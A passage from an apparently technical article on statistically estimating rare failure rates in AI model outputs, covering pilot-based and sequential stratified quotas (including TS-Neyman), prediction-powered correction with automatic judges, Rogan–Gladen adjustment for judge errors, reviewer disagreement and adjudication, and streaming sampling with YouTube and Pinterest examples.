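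Yamin's own, more formal rule uses the pilot to build a confidence interval for each standard deviation, then chooses the allocation with the smallest worst-case loss across those intervals. With two arms, this means using the midpoint of each interval in Neyman's formula. Fifty clean reviews in C are consistent with a standard deviation from zero to about 0.24, so a rule of this kind would still sample C. In Yamin's simulations, his rule never lost more than 0.09 percentage points compared with ignoring the pilot. With a pilot of 500, it captured 47% of the available gain in the stratified design, compared with 31% for quotas taken directly from the pilot.

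Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly *n*^(2/3) observations for a total budget of *n*, or about 100 out of 1,000. In the running example, a proportional pilot of that size would put 90 reviews in C and find no failures there 91% of the time. A pilot can show that A and B differ, but the team needs a minimum quota or a prior rate for C.

### How pilot labels bias the estimate

If the review quotas depend on what a pilot found, the plain average of all of a stratum's reviews, including those from the pilot, is a biased estimate of its failure rate.

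In stratum C, for example, a fixed sample of 50 gives an estimate of zero about 95% of the time and 1,800 failures or more the rest of the time. These estimates average out to the true 90. Suppose the team instead sets quotas directly from the pilot. If the pilot finds no failures in C, the estimate stays at zero. If it finds one, the estimated standard deviation jumps and C gets roughly 800 more reviews, which lower the observed failure rate to about one in 480. The very high estimates that balanced the zeros no longer occur, so the pooled estimate for C averages about 9 failures instead of 90.

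Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that sample averages are biased downward under a range of procedures like this, such as a clinical trial that tests promising treatments on more patients. Here, this bias makes the model look safer than it is. A minimum quota helps here too. If C always gets at least 450 reviews, the pooled estimate averages about 85 failures.

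Liu, Zou and colleagues measured the effect in practice. Their pilot used about a fifth of the labels, divided proportionally among the bins. They then set the remaining quotas using the spread between human labels and automatic scores in each bin of the pilot. To limit overreaction, they took the square root of that spread, and if any bin showed no spread, they used proportional quotas instead. With HelpSteer3 and the Qwen judge, this fallback applied in every simulation.

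The pilot labels and later labels were combined in three ways. *Pooling* averages all the labels in a bin. *Completion* uses each pilot label only for its own item and estimates everything outside the pilot from the later labels. *Composite* is a weighted average of the pilot result and the Completion result, with weights fixed before the pilot. Completion and Composite are unbiased even when the pilot determines the quotas.

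| Quotas after the pilot | Completion | Composite | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set from the pilot | 0 of 19 | 1 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Set from the scores | 4 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 17 of 19 |

The table shows how many of the 19 question-answering systems had a lower error than with proportional quotas and no pilot. With pilot-based quotas, Pooling had a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points, but it was more accurate than the unbiased methods for every system because its estimates varied less. Pooling was more accurate with score-based quotas than with pilot-based quotas for all 19 systems. On the preference data, pilot-based quotas were never more accurate than proportional ones.

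The score-based quotas in this experiment didn't use the pilot's results, yet they did better than the score-based quotas without a pilot, which had helped only 13 systems. This is probably because the first fifth of the labels was allocated proportionally and acted as a minimum quota. For the system whose error had risen by 71.7%, the increase fell to 25%.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Learning quotas from a pilot also makes confidence intervals unreliable. With pilot-based quotas and Pooling, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. When Liu, Zou and colleagues replaced each estimated variance with the correct one, coverage rose to between 87% and 95%. Also subtracting the bias brought coverage to about 95% for every system. Both corrections help explain why the intervals fail, but they aren't practical because they require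 the full set of human labels.

Composite's coverage was also too low, at 85% to 93%, even though its variance estimates were right on average. The median estimate was only 55% to 75% of the correct value, because most samples gave an estimate that was too small and a few gave one that was far too large.

Averaging the pilot-based quotas with another set partly fixed these problems. Averaging them with score-based quotas reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, typically by about 7%, compared with score-based quotas alone. Coverage improved to between 88% and 94%, still below the intended 95%. Averaging them with proportional quotas gave coverage of 92% to 94%, but beat the score-based quotas for only 8 systems. On the preference data, the mix with score-based quotas helped in only one of eight cases.

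For a team with scores but no earlier human labels, Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend proportional quotas within score bins. This is sensible for outcomes like theirs, where both verdicts are common. Proportional quotas lose more precision when failures are rare. In the running example, Neyman quotas cut the variance by more than half compared with proportional ones. A team that knows roughly how often each stratum fails can get most of that reduction by using those rates to fix its quotas in advance, which also avoids the bias from adaptive quotas.

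### Choosing outputs one at a time

Scores can also set each output's chance of selection individually, without strata. *Active statistical inference* selects items more often when the judge is uncertain about them, then applies sampling weights. A variant called RobustASI also uses a labeled pilot sample to set how far the chances move back toward uniform sampling.

How useful these methods look depends on what they are compared with. On AttributedQA, Liu, Zou and colleagues found that RobustASI had a lower error than the same method with uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems. But it beat proportional quotas within ten score bins for only 4 systems, and a capped version of active statistical inference beat them for 7. Most of the benefit came from using the scores at all, which simple bins already do.

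RobustASI also controls only the expected number of labels. It went over the planned 250 in about 48% of runs, which is awkward for a team with a fixed number of expert hours. Selecting items by score within each bin sometimes gave better results than random selection and sometimes worse.

Item-by-item methods may be more useful when failures are extremely rare. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) covers tasks with one example of interest per million others, such as finding records that refer to the same person. Its method updates each item's chance of selection as labels arrive, and on average it had a lower error than existing methods that used the same number of labels.

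### Updating after each review

If experts return their verdicts one by one, the team doesn't need separate pilot and main rounds. After each verdict, it could re-estimate each stratum's standard deviation and assign the next review to the stratum where it would reduce the variance most. This *plug-in greedy* rule fails in the same way as a small pilot. A stratum with no failures so far has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so it never gets another review that could correct the estimate.

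TS-Neyman, which Morikawa and colleagues introduced in June 2026, avoids this by treating each standard deviation as uncertain. TS stands for *Thompson sampling*, a method from the 1930s for making repeated choices under uncertainty. The procedure has five steps:

1. Review a few outputs, at least two, from every stratum.
2. For each stratum, draw at random one variance that is plausible given its reviews so far.
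3. Calculate how much one more review in each stratum would reduce the variance of the estimate if the drawn values were correct.
4. Review one output from the stratum with the largest reduction.
5. Update that stratum's results and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The random draw for stratum *h* is

*σ̃*ₕ² = [*ν*₀*s*₀² + (*n*ₕ − 1)*s*ₕ²] / *X*

Here *n*ₕ is the number of reviews so far and *s*ₕ² is their sample variance. The prior acts like *ν*₀ imaginary observations with a variance of *s*₀². *X* is a random number from a chi-square distribution with *ν*₀ + *n*ₕ − 1 degrees of freedom, which is also its average value. With few reviews, *X* varies a lot relative to its average, so a neglected stratum sometimes draws a high variance and gets another review. With many reviews, the draws settle near the sample variance. The reduction in step 3 is the priority used earlier to add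 reviews one at a time, with the drawn variance in place of the true one:

*N*ₕ²*σ̃*ₕ² / [*n*ₕ(*n*ₕ + 1)]

Suppose the team in the running example has done 50 reviews per stratum and found ten failures in A, one in B and none in C. It uses a prior with *ν*₀ = 2 and *s*₀² = 0.25. With *X* at its average of 51, the drawn variance for C is 0.5/51, or about 0.01. C's priority is then about 31,000, compared with about 920 for B and 65 for A. The next review therefore goes to C, whereas the plug-in rule would have sent no reviews there.

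As clean reviews accumulate in C, its priority falls and more reviews go to the other strata. After 1,000 reviews in total, C would have received roughly 600 if all of its reviews were clean, or 700 if one were a failure, close to the oracle allocation of 631. This match depends on the prior. With *s*₀² = 0.01, C would receive only about 300 if all of its reviews were clean.

### How close TS-Neyman gets to the oracle

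Morikawa and colleagues tested the method on an invented population of 100,000 outputs in five strata, with error rates from 2% to 35%. They also replayed it on the online comments described earlier, which they had sorted by a classifier's confidence. The table shows each method's mean squared error divided by the oracle's, over budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels.

| Method | Invented population | Online comments |
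|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Equal quotas | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Small pilot, then plug-in quotas | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Plug-in greedy | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |

The values below 1 are probably due to chance, since the simulations had a limited number of runs. TS-Neyman stayed close to the oracle throughout, while both plug-in methods did worse than equal quotas. On the comments, the plug-in methods also fell further behind the oracle as the budget grew. The oracle's error shrinks with more labels, but once the plug-in rule stops sampling a stratum, that stratum keeps only its first few labels. With 2,000 labels, the oracle gave the least confident stratum 703, TS-Neyman gave it 695 on average, and plug-in greedy gave it 1,506.

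Starting with more reviews per stratum helps the plug-in rule when outcomes are continuous. In one test with bell-shaped outcomes, its error was 68% above the oracle's with two starting reviews per stratum and equal to the oracle's with five. Five reviews are usually enough to estimate how much a continuous measurement varies, but they will almost always miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

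Another way to avoid neglecting a stratum is to add a safety margin to its estimated variance that is large when the stratum has few reviews and shrinks as they accumulate. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, developed such an *upper-confidence-bound* rule for evaluating classifiers. They also analyzed a pilot that uses a fixed share of the budget. With *k* strata and *n* labels, both methods' variance exceeds the oracle's by at most a constant times *k* log *n*/*n*². This excess shrinks faster than the variance itself, which falls in proportion to 1/*n*. The proof assumes that no stratum's variance is close to zero, so it is weak evidence that either method would work well for C with only 1,000 reviews.

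Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, compared these approaches on a related problem, dividing human labels among many survey questions that an AI model had already answered. All the methods used the AI answers to make the estimates more precise. In a simulation with 100 questions and 2,000 labels, the expected error was 3.4% above the oracle's for an upper-confidence-bound rule, 6.9% for a version of TS-Neyman and 36.4% for equal quotas. On a real survey with 68 questions and 4,000 labels, the gaps for the same three methods were 1.2%, 1.5% and about 10%, and a paid pilot came within 1.9% of the oracle. The upper-confidence-bound rule saved up to 22.7% of the labels in the simulation but at most 4.5% on the real survey, because the real questions differed less in difficulty.

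Sequential methods are harder to run than fixed quotas. TS-Neyman assumes that each verdict arrives before the next choice, but experts often work in batches and some verdicts come late. Ye and colleagues suggest recalculating the priorities after each batch. The final estimate also pools reviews whose number depended on earlier results. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the estimate's distribution approaches a bell curve with the oracle's variance as the number of reviews grows, but 1,000 reviews may be too few when C contains only 90 failures. Before relying on the intervals, a team should simulate its whole procedure on invented populations with plausible failure rates and count how often the intervals contain the true rate.

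## What can automatic judges add, and what do wrong labels cost?

So far, automatic scores have influenced which outputs experts read, but only the experts' verdicts have entered the estimate. An automatic judge can also contribute to the estimate in two ways. Experts can label a sample as before, with the judge's scores on all the outputs used to correct for chance differences between the sample and the full set. Alternatively, the judge can label outputs in bulk, while experts review a smaller sample to measure how often it is wrong. A poor judge can make the first method's estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, whereas any mistake about the judge's error rates biases the second method's estimate.

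### Correcting the experts' estimate

Suppose experts find 6 failures among the 280 outputs they read in stratum B, a rate of 2.1%. A judge has scored all 9,000 outputs in B, and the average score is 3.0%. Among the 280 that the experts read, the average is 3.5%. The sample happened to contain riskier outputs than the stratum as a whole, so 2.1% is probably too high. The corrected estimate allows for this:

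*p̂* = Σ *W*ₕ [*x*ₕ/*n*ₕ + *b*ₕ(*Z̄*ₕ − *z̄*ₕ)]

*Z̄*ₕ is the judge's average score over the whole stratum, *z̄*ₕ is its average over the reviewed outputs, and *b*ₕ is the weight the team gives the judge. A weight of 0 leaves the stratified estimate unchanged, while a weight of 1 lowers the estimate for B by half a point, to 1.6%. Over repeated random samples, *z̄*ₕ averages out to *Z̄*ₕ, so the correction averages zero. The estimate therefore stays unbiased even if the scores are useless, provided the team doesn't use the same labels to choose the weight.

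With a weight of 1, the formula takes the judge's average score and adds the average gap between the experts' verdicts and the judge's scores. Statisticians introduced this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) extended it to strata, each with its own weight. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues expected a judge's reliability to depend on the question. A judge may be accurate about the capital of France, for example, but poor at deciding whether advice on cooking a hamburger is acceptable. The best weight in a stratum is close to the slope of the straight line that predicts the experts' verdicts from the judge's scores.

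In one test, Fisch and colleagues used 2,727 computer-written summaries that people had rated for whether the source document supported them. They sorted the summaries into ten equal-sized strata by the automatic judge's score. With 300 human ratings, their method gave about as narrow a confidence interval as 600 ratings of randomly chosen summaries. But the method used the scores both to define the strata and to correct the estimate, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

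### Why rare failures gain less

The correction can remove only the variation that the scores explain. If *ρ* is the correlation between scores and verdicts within a stratum, the best weight reduces that stratum's variance by a fraction *ρ*². *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* calculates how many human ratings this saves. A study that would need 200 human ratings without a judge needs about 65 if *ρ*² is 0.7 and the judge rates 2,000 outputs. With unlimited automatic ratings, it would still need 60. If *ρ*² is 0.1, a study that would need 100 human ratings without a judge needs 92 when the judge rates 400 outputs.

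A judge can be right about nearly every output and still explain little of the variation in a rare failure. Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on the running example, and in every stratum it flags 80% of the failures and 1% of the acceptable outputs. In stratum C it would flag about 970 outputs, of which only 72 would be failures. The table shows how much of the variation the judge's verdicts explain, and how the best quotas change if the team uses the verdicts to correct the estimate.

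| Stratum | Variation explained (*ρ*²) | Neyman quota without the judge | Best quota with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flagged by the classifier | 71% | 89 | 55 |
| B: unflagged, sensitive domain | 49% | 280 | 233 |
| C: the rest | 6% | 631 | 712 |

The standard error falls from 0.14 to 0.12 percentage points. This is useful, but nearly all of the gain comes from A and B.

The quotas change because the experts' reviews are now used to measure the judge's errors. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, derive the allocation for randomized trials in which people would otherwise have to score every essay by hand. With a weight of 1, the variance formula is the usual one, except that *S*ₕ is the standard deviation of the judge's errors (the human score minus the judge's score). Neyman allocation then gives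 each stratum reviews in proportion to its size times *S*ₕ. If the judge scored every essay in a stratum exactly one point too high, one human score would be enough to measure the error, however much the essays themselves varied. If the judge were sometimes right and sometimes three points off, the stratum would need many more.

Mozer and colleagues also simulated 810 combinations of budget, judge quality and error pattern. Stratifying helped most when the judge's average error differed between strata. Optimal quotas helped further when the spread of errors differed between strata, especially with small budgets. When the judge was equally unreliable in every stratum, stratified sampling did about as well as simple random sampling.

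The weight *b*ₕ matters a great deal when failures are rare. In stratum C, the best weight for the judge's verdicts is only about 0.07. A weight of 1 would multiply C's variance by ten, because the judge's 900 or so false alarms add much more variance than the 90 failures do. A team can't reliably estimate the right weight from the experts' reviews, because if the experts find no failures in C, the fitted weight is zero and the estimate isn't corrected. To correct the estimate for C, the team has to set the weight in advance, perhaps from earlier months.

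### Correction after stratification

The team could instead use the judge's verdicts to split each of the three strata in two, then recalculate the Neyman quotas. If the team knew the true failure rates, this would reduce the standard error to 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.12 from correcting the estimate. Splitting the strata does better because experts can read the outputs the judge flagged at a higher rate. In stratum C, they would read about one in 9 of the flagged outputs and one in 169 of the others.

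In October 2026, Liu, Zou and colleagues measured how much the two uses of scores overlap, on the same chatbot preferences and question-answering systems they had used to test quotas. They divided the items into ten score bins with proportional quotas, then used the complete set of human labels to calculate the best possible linear correction in each bin. These corrections reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%.

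A real team would have to fit the weights from its own sample, which can add more error than the correction removes. On the preference data, fitting a separate weight in each of ten score bins raised the error by between 2.7% and 8.6%, whereas the same method without bins had reduced it by between 5% and 38%. Corrections that allowed for a curved relationship between scores and verdicts did little better, leaving the error between 0.6% lower and 3.3% higher with ten bins. Forming the strata had already used most of the information in the scores, and each bin had few labels for estimating a further correction.

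A team with scores for every output should therefore stratify by score first. Correction is more useful if the strata are coarse, or if experts reviewed a random sample before the scores were available.

### Letting the judge label in bulk

An automatic judge can label a million outputs for less than experts charge for a few thousand, so teams may prefer to report the share of outputs it flags. That share isn't the failure rate. Let *r* be the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of failures it flags, and *f* its *false-positive rate*, the share of acceptable outputs it wrongly flags. If *p* is the true failure rate, correctly flagged failures make up *rp* of all outputs and false alarms make up *f*(1 − *p*). The share of outputs the judge flags is the sum:

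*g* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *g* − *f* = (*r* − *f*)*p*, so

*p* = (*g* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The judge in the running example would flag 1.37% of the outputs, nearly three times the true failure rate of 0.47%. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate and dividing by 0.79 gives the true rate.

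The correction works this well only if the team knows *r* and *f*. If experts check the judge on 1,000 acceptable outputs, they should expect 10 false alarms, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual. The corrected failure rate would be 0.85% with 7 false alarms and 0.09% with 13. About 13% of the time there would be 14 or more, which would make the corrected rate negative.

Choi and colleagues give the approximate variance. With *M* automatic labels, and experts checking the judge on *n*₁ failures and *n*₀ acceptable outputs, it is

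[*g*(1 − *g*)/*M* + *p*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀] / (*r* − *f*)²

More automatic labels reduce only the first term. The other two depend on the experts' labels, and for rare failures the last term dominates because 1 − *p* is close to 1. A judge that barely distinguishes failures from acceptable outputs has a small *r* − *f*, which increases all three terms.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to make the correction more stable when human labels are scarce. Their method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and it restricts the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human-labeled outputs. This adds some bias but reduces random variation. A version with separate error rates in each stratum had up to roughly 30% lower mean squared error than the best competing method,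 and the gains were largest when labels were few.

### When a judge saves human labels

Checking a judge can take more expert time than reviewing the outputs directly. Choi and colleagues derive the number of direct random reviews that one calibration label replaces, assuming that automatic labels are free and unlimited:

*p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *f*)² / [*p*√(*r*(1 − *r*)) + (1 − *p*)√(*f*(1 − *f*))]²

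A value above 1 means that the judge saves human labels. They calculated the value for eight models, each judging the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test used in their audit simulation, only 6 pairs had a value above 1. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test whose questions include images, none did.

Many of the judges gave the right verdict most of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers, but the ratio was only 0.25, so calibrating the judge would take four times as many human labels as direct review. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, with 89% accuracy and a ratio of 1.45. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the correct answers but also 40% of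 the wrong ones.

These ratios rest on several favorable assumptions, including free automatic labels. The formula also assumes that the team knows the error rates well enough to split its labels optimally between right and wrong answers, and that it can find both kinds of answer without extra reviews. The baseline is simple random sampling, which stratified review usually beats. When Choi and colleagues included the price of running the judge, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs. Five of the six thresholds were below $5, so the judge's price is a smaller obstacle when the reviewer is a doctor.

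Rare failures make the problem harder. For the judge in the running example, the ratio is 0.29. The team would need about 3,500 human labels to match 1,000 simple random reviews, and about 8,000 to match 1,000 reviews under Neyman allocation. About 65 of the 3,500 should be failures. At a failure rate of 0.47%, experts would have to read nearly 14,000 random outputs to find that many. They couldn't take the 65 from outputs the judge had flagged, because by definition the judge caught every failure among them. The judge would save labels compared with simple random sampling only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.28% of acceptable outputs.

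### Small false-positive rates, large errors

A team can also skip the correction and report the share the judge flags. Whether that is reasonable depends mainly on false positives. Dobi and colleagues calculate the effect for a violation with a true rate of 0.1%. If the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable posts, the measured rate is 0.19%, and slightly more than half of the flagged posts are false alarms. Missing 10% of violations lowers the measured rate by 10% however rare they are, but the relative error from false alarms grows without limit as violations become rarer. OpenAI makes a similar point about detecting mental health emergencies, comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

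For this reason, Pinterest writes its judge's prompts to minimize false positives, provided the judge still catches enough violations. The company normally reports the uncorrected rate and tracks the judge's error rates separately. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the judge and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect.

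Estimating a small false-positive rate takes many acceptable outputs. To measure a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, experts would have to check about 25,000 of them. This is why Pinterest bases the size of its validation samples on the number of acceptable posts. A validation set in which half the items are violations is good for measuring sensitivity, but it wastes labels on violations if the main danger is false alarms.

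False alarms also raise the measured rate, so Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect. The team has the judge relabel the same posts and sends the flagged posts that most influence the estimate to policy experts. The experts usually find material that is close to what the policy prohibits, but the team still counts it as a labeling error because the metric has to follow the written policy.

### Experts make mistakes too

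The calculations so far have treated the experts' verdicts as correct, but the same formula applies to their mistakes. If experts caught every failure in the running example and wrongly rejected 0.1% of acceptable outputs, the stratified estimate would average 0.57% instead of 0.47%. If they wrongly rejected 1%, it would average 1.47%. Reviewing more outputs would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this error.

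An expert's mistake changes the estimate more in some strata than in others. If an expert mistakenly labels one acceptable output in stratum C a failure, the estimated total rises by about 143 failures, nearly a third of the true 470. The same mistake in stratum A adds about 11. Experts may also be least alert in C, after reading hundreds of acceptable outputs in a row.

Experts also disagree. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to evaluate more than 1,800 model responses involving serious mental health situations, and they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes and every clinician were equally reliable, each would be wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. But some of the disagreement may reflect real differences of clinical opinion. These were also difficult conversations, and the same clinicians would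 presumably agree far more often on easier ones. A team reviewing flagged conversations should still expect a similar level of disagreement.

The 2009 legal track of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, gives an idea of how many verdicts a second review can change. Assessors decided which documents were relevant to a legal request. Competing teams could appeal, and a designated authority on each topic made the final decision. The authorities reversed 1,552 of the 5,386 decisions that a document was relevant, or 29%. They reversed less than 3% of the 41,913 decisions that a document was not relevant, but that still added 1,100 documents to the relevant set.

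Appeals find errors but don't measure how common they are, because nobody checks uncontested decisions. On one TREC topic, no team appealed any of the 6,860 "not relevant" decisions, so the appeals gave no information about how many were wrong. Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Assessor error in stratified evaluation* that an authority should instead check a sample of the assessments, so that the organizers could estimate the error rates.

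### Second reviews and adjudication

A second review is useful only if the team has decided what to do when reviewers disagree. One option is a majority vote among three people. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared this with a single professional reviewer, using policy experts' decisions as the standard. In two policy areas, the majority caught 3.3 and 2.8 percentage points more of the violations, and its false-positive rate was 1.9 and 1.3 points lower. If three reviewers each made independent mistakes 10% of the time, their majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. But two reviewers who share a misunderstanding of the policy will outvote the third, even if the third is right.

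The other option is *adjudication*, where a senior expert decides the contested cases. It costs less than sending every output to three people, because the adjudicator reads only some of them. But an adjudicator who reads only the disagreements will miss cases where both reviewers made the same mistake. Sending the adjudicator a random sample of the agreed cases as well makes it possible to estimate how often that happens.

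A team that can't afford two reviews of everything can have a senior expert check a random sample of the first reviewers' verdicts in each stratum. Let *g*ₕ be the share of outputs that the first reviewers called failures, *u*ₕ the share of checked failures that the senior expert upholds, and *v*ₕ the share of checked passes that the senior expert changes to failures. The corrected failure rate for the stratum is

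*g*ₕ*u*ₕ + (1 − *g*ₕ)*v*ₕ

This follows the same logic as prediction-powered inference, with the first reviewers in place of the judge. It doesn't require knowing the reviewers' sensitivity or false-positive rate in advance.

In the running example, the senior expert should check every failure found in C. There will usually be at most one, so this takes very little time, and it removes the false alarms that would distort the estimate most. But checking only failures can't reveal missed ones and can only lower the estimated failure rate, so the expert also has to check some of the passes.

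That second task is difficult when failures are rare. If the senior expert checks 100 of the 630 passes in C and changes one to a failure, that output represents about 900 in the population. If none of the 100 changes, the miss rate could still be up to 3%, by the rule of three. A team can realistically check for false alarms in C but will learn little about missed failures there, and should say so when it reports the estimate.

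Some disagreements arise because the written standard doesn't settle the case. A senior expert can decide such a case, but another might decide it differently next month, so rewriting the standard is more useful than collecting more votes. Until then, the team can report the failure rate under both readings of the standard. The two rates can be far apart, as the audit of AI scribes showed.

### Measuring error rates by stratum

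Error rates often differ between strata because borderline outputs are more common among those a classifier has flagged. Automatic judges' error rates often differ between strata too. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* cites a study in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

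An average error rate from a stratified sample can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose the experts in the running example catch every failure and wrongly fail acceptable outputs only in A, at a rate of 5%. The stratified estimate then averages 0.51%, which is slightly too high. Under Neyman quotas, the experts read about 976 acceptable outputs and wrongly fail between three and four of them, an unweighted false-positive rate of 0.36%. Using that rate in the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a failure rate of 0.15%, less than a third of the truth. The corrected estimate is much further from the truth than the original because A supplies 7% of the acceptable outputs in the sample but only 0.8% of those in the population.

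Applying the sampling weights fixes this, giving a false-positive rate of 0.04% and a corrected estimate of 0.47%. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure the judge's error rates on a random part of the same weighted sample they use for the main estimate. They warn that a validation set assembled for convenience would give the wrong rates if errors are more common among risky or widely seen posts.

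The team could instead correct each stratum separately, but it can't estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of failures caught) in C from the one failure that experts might find there. For a stratum with no labeled failures, the method of Shen and colleagues would allow any sensitivity from about 12.5% to 87.5%. The team therefore has to assume that the judge is as sensitive in C as in A and B, which is doubtful if C contains the failures that are hardest for automatic systems to recognize.

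Using experts to calibrate a judge adds another source of error. Choi and colleagues point out that if the human labels are unreliable, the measured error rates reflect the judge's agreement with those reviewers rather than its accuracy. Correcting for the reviewers' mistakes requires a set of carefully adjudicated outputs, and the size of that set eventually limits the precision of the estimate, however many ordinary reviews the team adds. If each output has only one verdict and the team knows nothing about the reviewers' reliability, it can't determine the true failure rate from the data alone.

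A team therefore has to decide how to split its budget between first reviews and checks of those reviews. At Pinterest, day-to-day changes in the estimates for many policy areas come more from inconsistent labeling and shifts in what people post than from sampling error. When labeling quality is the limit, Dobi and colleagues advise spending on better instructions for the judge and human checks of selected labels rather than on a larger sample, which won't make the estimate more trustworthy.

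## How does the method run on a live stream?

The calculations so far treat the 100,000 outputs as a finished pool. A deployed model produces outputs all day, so nobody knows the size of each stratum until the day ends. Today's estimate also has to be comparable with yesterday's, even if the classifier has changed.

If the operator logs every output, the team can wait until midnight, count the outputs in each stratum and draw the sample as before. The team needs another method if the operator keeps only a small part of the traffic because of storage costs or privacy rules.

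### Sampling before the day is over

*Reservoir sampling* draws a random sample in one pass, without knowing how many outputs will arrive. For each stratum, the software keeps a reservoir the size of its quota, such as 631 outputs for stratum C. It gives each output arriving in that stratum a random key between 0 and 1, and keeps the 631 outputs with the smallest keys. Because the keys don't depend on an output's content or arrival time, the reservoir is a random sample of everything that has arrived in the stratum so far (Efraimidis, 2010, *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams*).

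A counter for each stratum supplies the sampling weights at the end of the day. If 90,000 outputs arrive in C, each reviewed output represents about 143 of them. If 120,000 arrive, it represents about 190. Experts should wait until the day closes, because a later output may replace one they have already read. The team could instead select each output in C with a fixed chance of 1 in 143. Experts could then start at once, but their workload would rise and fall with traffic.

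The team can lower a quota during the day by discarding the outputs with the largest keys. Raising one is harder, because afternoon outputs will be overrepresented if the software simply starts accepting more new arrivals. Nguyen, Shih and colleagues (2018), in *Variance-Optimal Offline and Streaming Stratified Random Sampling*, solve this by applying the same cutoff to new arrivals as to old ones. They accept an output only if its key is no larger than the smallest key the stratum has discarded so far. Suppose 500 outputs have arrived in stratum A by noon, the reservoir holds 89, and the team decides to double the quota. The cutoff is then about 0.18, so if another 500 outputs arrive by the end of the day, filling the 89 extra places will take about the rest of the day.

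Nguyen and colleagues prove that, because of this delay, the variance of any method with such limited storage can, in the worst case, exceed that of the best sample drawn afterwards by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of strata. This happens when one stratum suddenly becomes much more variable after the software has discarded most of its outputs. On real data, their method usually came close to the best possible variance. Because a random selection from a reservoir is still a random sample of its stratum, a team can avoid most of the problem by keeping larger reservoirs than it needs, perhaps 2,000 outputs per stratum, and setting the final quotas at the end of the day.

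### Quotas based on earlier days

YouTube has used daily stratified sampling and human review to estimate the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Barnett (2021) assessed the system in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a report commissioned by Google. YouTube sorted views into four strata by the video's classifier score and put views of unscored videos, such as those uploaded shortly before the sample was drawn, in a fifth. Barnett illustrated the quotas with a hypothetical day of 4,000 reviews.

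| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

These Neyman quotas give a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for simple random sampling. A single day's estimate is still rough, because 0.054 points is more than a quarter of the overall violation rate of 0.20%. Averaging 91 such days would give a margin of error of about 0.011 points, close to the 0.010 that YouTube published for the first quarter of 2021.

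YouTube revised the quotas every day using each stratum's violation rate over the previous 90 days. This history avoids the problem of the small pilot. On Barnett's figures, reviewers would find about one violation a day in the lowest-risk stratum, or about 94 in 90 days. Barnett suggested that YouTube consider a 30-day window, which would react faster to changes and still contain about 31 violations from that stratum, enough to set a quota that depends on the square root of the rate.

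Quotas based on earlier days don't bias today's estimate if the estimate uses only today's reviews. The team can also average the daily estimates without adding bias. But pooling a stratum's reviews from several days into one average brings back the bias that a pilot can cause.

Some verdicts arrive late, so YouTube waited 14 days after the end of each quarter before calculating its estimate. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes two problems with calculating it too early. If violations take longer to confirm than acceptable videos, the early estimate will be too low, and no weighting can correct it. If reviewers start with the highest scores, most of the missing verdicts will be for low-scoring videos. The team can correct for this by dividing the violations in each stratum by the number of completed reviews in that stratum, as long as the missing verdicts within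 a stratum are no different from the rest.

### Selection without strata

Pinterest's system, which Dobi and colleagues described in February 2026, has run daily for over a year. It measures content that users post, but the sampling method would work equally well for the outputs of an AI model. A language model does most of the labelling, so Pinterest can use between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day for a single policy area, far more than most teams could get from experts.

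Pinterest replaces strata with a selection probability that rises smoothly with a post's views and risk score. Dobi and colleagues give post *j* the selection weight

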